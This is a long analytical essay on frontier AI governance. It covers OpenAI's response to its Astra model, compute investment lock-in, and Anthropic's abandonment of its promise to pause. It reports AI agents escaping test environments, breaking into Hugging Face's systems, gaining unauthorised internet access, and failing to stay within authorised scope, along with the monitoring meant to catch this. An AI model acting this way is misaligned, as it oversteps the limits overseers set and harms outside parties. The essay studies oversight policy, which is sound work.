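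OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. But only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders later. The framework does not require a restricted release, but it lists limiting access to trusted users as one way to show that a model is safe enough.

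Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would also block some legitimate work on finding and fixing security flaws. The restriction could also reduce sales of defensive cyber tools, which OpenAI considers a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). But the company can give more people these functions at any time, whereas it would struggle to undo the effects of giving them to everyone at once.

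OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient 25 days after its first warning about Astra. This was quick for a response that the framework had not specified, partly because OpenAI had been improving its cyber safeguards with each new model since February. It had also been rebuilding the security of its research systems since July, for a different reason.

### What the trigger caused and what the breach caused

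In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Astra was not involved. A company that tightens its safeguards after such an incident is reacting late, which triggers were meant to prevent, so changes prompted by an incident need to be distinguished from changes prompted by reaching a trigger.

| Measure | Main cause | Reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of research jobs in which models could run code or use the internet | Breach | OpenAI imposed it immediately after the breach |
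| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Breach | OpenAI later linked it to the breach and to repairing its training systems |
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools for GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger models | Mostly the breach | It covers models below Critical |
| Strictest security for Astra, and monitoring whenever it uses tools | Trigger | OpenAI cited its finding of 7 August |
| Hold on the largest training run | Both | OpenAI wanted safer training systems and more evidence of alignment |
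| Restricted access to Astra's cyber functions | Trigger | OpenAI cited Astra's abilities |
| Revision of the Preparedness Framework | Both | OpenAI cited the breach and Astra together |

OpenAI's announcements don't fully separate its response to the breach from its response to Astra's results. On 18 August it gave both as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it said that the two-week pause had followed the breach. Neither announcement gives the dates of the pause, so outsiders can't check whether it began before 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That is plausible for the restrictions on Astra but much less so for the suspension that OpenAI imposed straight after the breach.

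On this evidence, the breach caused most of the broad stoppages, while the trigger had narrower effects, mainly on Astra. The trigger still worked as a capability trigger should, because OpenAI held Astra to stricter rules and limited its release based on what tests had shown it could do, before anyone had used it to cause harm.

The breach probably also made it easier to carry out the response the trigger required. By 7 August OpenAI had already begun to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. Without those weeks of work, it might have had to stop developing Astra for longer or accept weaker safeguards. Nobody can know which it would have chosen. Part of its readiness in August seems to have come from an accident rather than planning.

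OpenAI had foreseen the danger and built safeguards against it, and its failure in July was mainly a failure to apply them. Its later tests suggested that the safeguards it used for customers would have prevented the breach. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its biggest training runs, which it thought were the most dangerous, and it was not monitoring the model that got out. The framework's entry for High cyber capability requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", which may not cover the test where the danger first appeared.

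Constantin questioned whether the trigger had come in time, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before 7 August, with safeguards deliberately lowered. The warning did come late for the risk of a model acting on its own. But the breach did far less damage than OpenAI's definition of severe harm describes, and the company changed its practices within weeks. Learning from a small accident while the problem is still easy to fix fits Collingridge's advice to keep control costs low. It is a poor substitute for a trigger only because a small accident may not come before a large one.

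### Later pauses and the unfinished framework

OpenAI stopped training again in September. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access that it should not have had. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, from the Russian news outlet The Insider, reports that work resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

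This pause was also a response to an incident, but OpenAI was better prepared than in July. The stronger isolation introduced over the summer had failed, but according to The Insider, the company says its monitor detected the problem. This is some evidence that OpenAI's new safeguards worked together, even though the company still had to stop for a week and a half to repair one of them.

OpenAI also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) gives this as an example of waiting when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in September, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If so, OpenAI held the model back because of its behaviour rather than a newly discovered ability. OpenAI had defended Astra's release partly by arguing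 that Astra respected its limits, and it could not make that argument for a successor that did not. Safeguards that are sufficient for one model may therefore need to be reassessed for the next, even when both have the same capability rating.

OpenAI has since moved towards a different kind of rule. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such rigour is difficult for AI because each new level of capability brings surprises. By November, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), every research job that ran a model as an agent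 needed an approved safety case, and OpenAI could stop such jobs centrally.

Unlike most if-then commitments, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer from the start. It would also reduce the specification gap, because engineers would explain how they intend to control a particular model when they are about to train it, instead of guessing years ahead. But the company would already want to begin by then, and someone would still have to decide how convincing the argument must be. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It says its safety advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

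OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised Preparedness Framework by mid-November, three months after announcing it. In October it updated a separate document, the Model Spec, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as a guide to how its models should behave. OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how the company complies with new laws and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. As far as is publicly known, the April 2025 text still applies. If an OpenAI model reaches Critical in biology or in AI self-improvement, the published response is to halt development until the company has worked out what the safeguards should be.

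## How much of AI development can still be changed at that point

When a developer holds back a model that has reached its trigger, its data centres keep running, its supply contracts stay in force and its rivals keep training. Even a response that works perfectly may therefore leave most of AI development on the same course. Collingridge's theory of how to keep a technology's course easy to change offers a way to judge how much choice remains once a model has reached its trigger.

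### Decisions that people can correct

Collingridge worked on the entrenchment problem because he did not expect anyone to solve the information problem. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* stresses that he criticised his own dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his argument. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge held that people will always make mistakes, so he preferred decisions that people can correct to decisions that rest on a good forecast. By his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake has only small costs that they can remove quickly and at little expense.

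Several of Collingridge's measures follow from this. Control cost is the cost of remedying a mistake, and response time is how long it takes to find and correct it. A technology is insensitive to error if people who choose wrongly and then correct the choice end up almost as well off as if they had chosen rightly. Flexibility is the range of other options people still have.

Suppose a town expects to need 1,000 megawatts of electricity. It can build one large power station for 100 million pounds, or twenty small ones for 6 million each, 120 million in total. If demand reaches only half the forecast, a town building small stations can stop after the tenth, having spent 60 million instead of 100 million. If the forecast is right, the flexibility of small stations costs an extra 20 million.

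Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, but thought people could judge a technology's flexibility from the technology alone, without predicting what would happen to it. Croy objects that people can't tell whether flexibility is worth the expense without some prediction. In the invented example, the small stations have the lower expected cost only if the chance of half-size demand is more than one in three. Croy adds that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He also argues that a less flexible course can be reasonable when time is short, as in the race to the moon. He asks only that some of the options people are developing always be correctable.

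His objection is weaker for the computers AI runs on, because their buyers and sellers price contracts of different lengths. A developer can at least ask what it would cost to lease for one year instead of five.

Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge distinguished correcting an error from controlling a technology. A particular mistake may be easy to correct even when people can't change the technology's direction effectively, affordably and in time. An if-then commitment is mainly a way to correct errors. It lets a developer stop or restrict a model that would otherwise be dangerous, but it gives nobody else much say in what the industry builds next.

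### Signs of an inflexible technology

Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, high capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such technologies can be cheap to run once they are working, but a society that has chosen wrongly needs a long time and a lot of money to change course.

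AI now shows all of these signs. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Most of the money went on chips and data centres, and three of the companies spent more than their businesses brought in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025 and were $45.2 billion short a year later. The four companies and Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

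The developers that use the data centres have also made spending commitments, and the most detailed evidence is Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing power, with about half due through 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion.

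Other published totals are lower because they count different things. Anthropic blacked out the total in the version it filed on 26 October, and MarketWatch added firm commitments to possible spending to get a figure of up to $807 billion. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating these figures as interchangeable. Reuters also described the terms, under which about 80 percent of the spending either could not be cancelled or would be owed whether or not Anthropic used the machines.

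Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. From December 2026 it expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had expected, because other companies delivered some data-centre capacity late.

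The electricity grid may also need new connections, stronger lines and more power stations to supply data centres. In June 2026 the American energy regulator told all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users. As operators rebuild the grid around data centres, other people's investments come to depend on the AI industry's plans.

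The comparison with nuclear power has limits, because chips don't last nearly as long as power stations. Microsoft said that about 75 percent of its capital spending in one quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from about 50 percent a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). A company that has to replace its machines every few years gets regular chances to buy fewer. It can also use the same chips to train a dangerous model, test a safe one or monitor either.

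But short-lived equipment makes any single delay more expensive, because it loses value far faster than a building does when idle. Such equipment accounts for three-quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion, or about $34 billion. If it lasts five years and loses value evenly, it loses about $565 million a month, whether or not anyone uses it.

Customers have committed themselves much less than suppliers have. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time while Anthropic's obligations remain. Those who leave may go to a rival, so the freedom to switch makes any one developer replaceable but does little to reduce dependence on AI itself.

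### Building for forecast demand

Collingridge described one way an industry can lock itself in, which he called the hedging circle. In his example, electricity planners assumed generous growth in demand and built large power stations to be on the safe side. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, so demand grew and the forecast seemed right. Because the planners equated a mistake with a shortage, expanding the same system always looked less risky than building smaller plants or saving energy.

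Collingridge was writing about energy, so applying this circle to computing capacity is an interpretation. Computing capacity also has long lead times, so a developer has to forecast its needs more than a year ahead, and it fears a shortage. Anthropic says it has consistently had more customer demand than computing power to meet it. It therefore signs contracts for more, most of which it must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. When the machines arrive, the developer has a strong reason to use them fully, either by making its models cheaper to use or by training larger ones. Customers then build products around the cheaper service, and the next forecast starts from a higher level of use.

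Developers are also the largest users of their own computing capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its computing budget on serving paying customers and at least 66 percent on training, research and its own use of its models. A developer with spare capacity can create demand by starting a bigger training run, whereas electricity planners had to wait for households to buy more appliances.

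Other evidence counts against this interpretation. If customers really are waiting for capacity, supply is following demand. Anthropic cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent with Claude Opus 5.5, but it attributes this partly to greater efficiency and says it preserved its profit margins. A company with empty data centres would be under pressure to accept a lower margin. Investors are also a check. Finance.ua reports that the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their quarterly results.

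A better test of the hedging circle will come when the machines now on order arrive. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will then cost an average of $103 billion a year. If the company has to lower its margins or invent new uses for the machines to keep them running, the hedging circle will look like a good description. If customers take all the capacity at profitable prices, a simpler explanation will be enough.

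The forecasts behind these orders depend partly on selling models that don't exist yet. If an if-then commitment required the developer to hold one of those models back, the forecast would be wrong. The cost of holding a model back therefore begins to rise when the developer signs the contracts, possibly long before any test gives a warning.

### One model, one developer and the whole industry

A developer can quickly change what happens to a single model, as long as nobody else has the weights. For example, OpenAI can widen or narrow access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions at any time, at the cost of some sales. In Collingridge's terms, the response time is short and the control cost is modest.

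Even at this level, changes become more disruptive as use grows. Mint reports that Anthropic's models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, but having to withdraw the model its engineers relied on would slow down much of the company, including the people repairing the fault. Anthropic could fall back on an older model, so keeping one in working order would be a cheap way to stay flexible.

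A developer can also pause all its most advanced work, as OpenAI did for 11 days in September. A pause need not be as ruinous as the size of the contracts suggests, because the machines used for training can do other work. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared resource and could move some of it from training to serving waiting customers, which might even increase its revenue for a few months.

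A rough calculation suggests how long a developer could afford to release nothing new. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Suppose Anthropic released nothing new, its revenue stayed at that level, and it paid the full $103 billion a year on its five largest contracts. It would be $36 billion a year short before any other expenses, and its cash would cover the gap for about three and a half years. If half its revenue went to rivals, the gap would be about $69 billion a year and the cash would last less than two years.

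The company's salaries, commissions and other contracts would shorten both periods, but a pause of several months would not obviously bankrupt it. The greater difficulty is that rivals would keep releasing better models and could take customers who would not return when the pause ended.

The industry as a whole is much harder to change. Fitzgerald's figures show that between July and October 2026 the four big spenders barely changed their plans for the year, even though the Hugging Face breach, Astra's Critical rating and OpenAI's two pauses all happened in those months.

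| Company | Planned 2026 spending, as of July | Planned 2026 spending, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

Only Microsoft made a reduction, and that was because of late deliveries. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could together spend up to $1.163 trillion that year.

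These plans are weak evidence of how a more serious response would affect spending. OpenAI is not one of the four companies, its pauses lasted days or weeks, and it released Astra soon after rating it Critical, so a cloud company had little reason to cancel a data centre. If several developers stopped for a year, spending might well fall. The figures still show that one company can carry out its response with almost no effect on the industry's investment.

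Published weights are even harder to change, because nobody can recall the copies. If Meta, Mistral or xAI released a model this way and it turned out to be dangerous, the company could do little more than stop offering downloads and improve the next version.

Public weights also limit what a developer can achieve by restricting its own model. The restriction delays free access to a capability by at most the time that models with public weights take to catch up with the leading private models, unless the companies that publish weights keep the same commitment. If catching up takes six months and defenders need a year to repair the software that the capability could be used to attack, they will be about half finished when the capability becomes freely available.

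### Investing on the assumption that models will pass the trigger

Developers order computing capacity 12 to 18 months before they receive it, which is a problem for the claim that commitments keep AI development open to change. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about six- to fourteenfold in that time. A developer could therefore order machines before a model reached the trigger and receive them after models had passed a fourfold buffer.

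The buffer would have to be at least sixfold, and perhaps fourteenfold, for the warning to come before developers order the machines. The trigger would then catch many more harmless models. With a smaller buffer, developers would have to commit their money before they know whether their own rules will let them use the machines as they intended.

Anthropic appears to be quite openly raising money to pass one of its own triggers. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company tells investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Its trigger for automated research is meant to capture that kind of progress.

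This doesn't break the commitment, which lets Anthropic pass the trigger once it has the safeguards. The danger is a schedule with no room for late safeguards. Once Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceXAI reach their full amount, it will owe them whether or not its next model is ready to release. The commitment still allows Anthropic to delay that model, but the response cost would be higher, so the commitment would have to be more reliable to be better than acting early.

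Infrastructure can be built with more room for delay. *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000), a study of the British nuclear reprocessing plant THORP, concludes that technology policy should give much more attention to keeping infrastructure reversible and adaptable. An AI developer could take delivery in smaller steps, or pay suppliers for the right to postpone a delivery if a model reaches a trigger before its safeguards are ready. If Reuters' figures are right, about 20 percent of Anthropic's planned $518 billion, or some $104 billion, was neither fixed nor owed regardless of use, so suppliers accept some flexibility. More flexibility would cost more, and a developer that insisted on it might lose scarce capacity to a rival that didn't.

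### Whether a known requirement changes what developers build

Supporters of if-then commitments can reply that long lead times also work in their favour, because a developer that knows which safeguards it will need can include them in its orders. Suppose a developer wants 100 units of capacity for its models, and monitoring them takes another 20 percent, as OpenAI estimates for its own models. If the developer knows about the monitoring in time, it can order 120 units. If it learns of the requirement only when 100 units arrive, it must use about 17 of them for monitoring. It then loses a sixth of its planned work, which gives it a much stronger reason to monitor less.

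Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers and OpenAI's High cyber safeguards are some evidence that developers prepare in this way. But the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and both companies had commercial reasons to prevent misuse anyway.

Astra is the contrary case, because OpenAI's engineers could hardly have ordered enough secure capacity to meet a Critical standard that didn't exist. Judging from these few examples, a commitment seems to influence investment much more when the response is detailed enough to build than when it is only an outline.

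Public figures are not enough to determine how large that influence is. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing power between training, research and customers, so outsiders can't tell how much it reserves for testing and monitoring. The evidence for continued investment is stronger, because companies publish their spending plans and Anthropic has described its contracts to the US securities regulator.

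The two effects can also occur together. A commitment can lead a developer to prepare its safeguards early, yet the developer may still order as many machines as it would have without one. In the monitoring example, it orders 20 percent more machines, so the safeguard makes its models easier to correct but adds to the investment that makes the industry harder to redirect.

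## Keeping the commitment once it becomes costly

Anthropic's suppliers could go to court if it refused to pay for computing power it had ordered. When companies began promising in 2023 to hold back dangerous models, nobody had a comparable legal claim to enforce those promises. Yet a developer may have to pay its suppliers and hold back a model in the same month, if the model reaches the commitment's capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready.

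### Why a promise worth making may not be worth keeping

Even when a promise is the best one to make, keeping it may not be the best choice when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy, and anyone who foresees this has little reason to heed the announcement. The government ends up with both the houses and the flood defences, even though it meant well throughout and learned nothing new.

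A developer that makes an if-then commitment gets many of the benefits early. The promise attracts staff who worry about safety, reassures politicians and may persuade rivals to promise something similar. Most of the drawbacks come later, if a model reaches the trigger.

Suppose a developer promises to pause if certain conditions are met, and the promise brings it benefits worth 30 from recruits and politicians. There is an even chance that it will have to pause, and pausing would lose it 40. Making the promise and keeping it is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 on average, so the developer does better than if it had promised nothing. But once it has to pause, it already has the 30 and can avoid losing 40 by breaking the promise. If recruits and politicians expect this, they won't provide the benefits. The developer therefore gains from anything that would make it lose more than 40 by breaking the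 promise.

A developer may break its promise for public-spirited reasons, like the government in Kydland and Prescott's model. In the earlier expected-cost calculation, the response cost 40 and prevented a loss of 250. If there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway, holding back prevents an expected loss of only 25, which is less than the response costs, so a developer that cared only about society would go ahead. A selfish developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would go ahead even without a reckless rival. Both could cite competition as their reason, so outsiders would struggle to tell them apart.

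In the same calculation, if the right trigger, timely detection and a ready response each have a 90 percent chance, the developer must keep its word at least 82 percent of the time for the commitment to do as well as acting early. If it keeps its word only half the time, the expected cost is about 40, compared with 30 for acting early and 50 for waiting.

### What could make a promise bind

| Source of pressure | How it would work | What the companies' frameworks had in early 2026 |
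|---|---|---|
| Law | A regulator or court could penalise a broken promise | The frameworks began as voluntary policies, though some governments had started to regulate them |
| Contract | A customer, investor or other party could sue | The frameworks were company policies, not agreements with anyone |
| Reputation | The developer would lose staff, customers or political goodwill | This was the main source of pressure |
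| Outside verification | Independent reviewers could reveal a breach that the developer had hidden | Reviews were limited, and companies chose most of what outsiders saw |
| Matching promises | Stopping would cost less because rivals would stop too | About a dozen companies had similar frameworks, but each had made its promises separately |

When Karnofsky developed the idea with METR in 2023, he did not expect the promises to be ironclad, but he was counting on companies to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had themselves linked to safety. Embarrassment probably works best against small lapses, because it doesn't grow in proportion to what a company gives up by keeping its promise. A company that would accept a week's delay to avoid bad headlines might not accept a year's.

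Verification catches a company that secretly breaks its rule but not one that openly changes it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, but Anthropic could still revise an inconvenient rule rather than break it.

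Matching promises would help most with the problem of reckless rivals, who might give a public-spirited developer a reason to go ahead. But companies would have to trust one another to keep those promises despite the same temptations to break them. Many of the frameworks instead use escape clauses to deal with rivals.

### Escape clauses

When METR introduced responsible scaling policies in 2023, it suggested a clause that would let a developer continue scaling despite its commitments. The developer would have to believe that its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and have exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer offers a shorter version, which would let a developer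 drop its commitments if a company that did not share them was close to building more capable models. The primer refers readers to METR for more detailed wording.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how the clause allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions grew broader. In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened them only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's triggers, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

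OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This clause is harder to use than Anthropic's was, because it requires an actual release, not just the expectation that a rival is about to pass a trigger.

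An escape clause makes a promise more believable by excluding the cases in which the developer would be most likely to break it. It also works like a second if-then commitment, triggered by a rival's actions. The developer has to judge the rival's models and safeguards, which it knows much less about than its own, and it benefits from concluding that the rival is dangerous.

When many companies have such clauses, one careless developer can release all the others from their commitments. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. If each independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its commitment, the chance that all of them will is about 57 percent (0.95¹¹). The real odds could be better, because several of the eleven may never build a model that worries Anthropic. They could also be worse, because some strong competitors may have no framework.

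### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the most important test of these promises so far, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development without using an escape clause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's first policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outstripped its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

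Anthropic had by then loosened several of the supporting rules. According to the list of changes in version 3.1, in October 2024 it dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also doubled the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six because it found that frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below.

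Other changes made the policy stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a trigger for AI research and began requiring its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each trigger. Throughout these revisions it kept its basic rule of stopping if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough.

Anthropic gave up that rule on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in some circumstances, which version 3.1 sets out in an appendix on competitors.

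| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own highly capable models are at least as well protected |
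| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't cover the situation that originally worried Anthropic, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. They may also not apply when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, which it expects to be the case often. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if others didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

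"Highly capable" is also a narrow term, referring only to models that reach the trigger for automated AI research. The ability to help novices make biological weapons would not be enough to activate the promises of delay. For a model with that ability, Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep that promise.

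According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. If so, its promises of delay could already matter. But one promise applies only if no competitor is close, which Anthropic would find hard to show while OpenAI is pursuing its own automated researcher. The other applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every close competitor's safeguards. Anthropic could therefore quite easily have a highly capable model and no duty to delay it.

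In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix does not cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification. The new wording is much weaker than the old rule, because a company can strongly consider pausing and then decide against it. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

### Anthropic's reasons

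Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. It says that if the careful developers stopped and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

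Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the escape clause if the conflict it feared arose. Instead, it changed the rule in version 3.0 to prepare for that conflict, which it thought likely but acknowledged had not yet arisen.

Anthropic also said that its triggers had not worked as it had hoped. It had expected that when a model reached one, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, the evidence fell in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic could switch on its own safeguards as a precaution, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case that everyone else should do the same. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and economic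 growth.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the work on version 3.0. He doubted that within about two years the company could protect its models against the most capable states unless it paused, possibly for years, or restricted the models' use so severely that the effect would be much the same. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need that protection by then. Karnofsky believed that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He did not rule out supporting such a pause in future, but he did not want the company to have promised one.

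Karnofsky's most interesting objection is that the old policy put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they decided that a model had reached one of the higher triggers, the company might have to stop work, with little obvious benefit to the public. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models had not reached them, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. If he is right, a stricter promise can be less reliable, because it makes people more reluctant to conclude that a trigger has been reached. The four steps that a commitment depends on would then not be independent.

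This is a good argument against letting a company judge its own results when it stands to lose from them, but a weaker one against the promise itself, since Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by giving the decision to someone outside the company. Karnofsky was wary of relying on outside reviewers because there was little experience with them and few organisations were both expert and free of ties to Anthropic.

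He also concluded that goals motivate a company when they are difficult but achievable. Building classifiers against weapons requests was such a goal, and the old policy got many departments to work on it. The higher security levels seemed so far out of reach that staff could not plan for them in the same way. Anthropic therefore replaced the duty to stop with a roadmap of public goals, which it describes as ambitious but achievable, and with risk reports every three to six months. These reports also cover models that Anthropic uses internally, if they pose significant additional risks.

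Some early evidence supports this approach. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. It was only moderately confident that it could do this by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded on 6 October 2026, with an automated system. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it did not have to give up a model to succeed. This is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a goal conflicted with a release.

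### Who had relied on the promise

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They describe three choices Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow.

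They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on its competitors, such as guaranteeing minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. A company could keep such promises without stopping work, so competition is a poor reason to leave them out.

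Many critics agree that the old policy was a mistake and object to how Anthropic had presented it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break its word. He doesn't think Anthropic should pause simply because it once said it would. But he believes the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another.

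He quotes a comment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, dismissed a critic's complaint that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger pointed to a bolded passage that committed Anthropic to pausing whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. Hubinger has since replied that he was only explaining where the policy's lines were, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. His words can be read that way, but someone deciding whether to trust the company would have wanted to know that it might move the lines when they became inconvenient.

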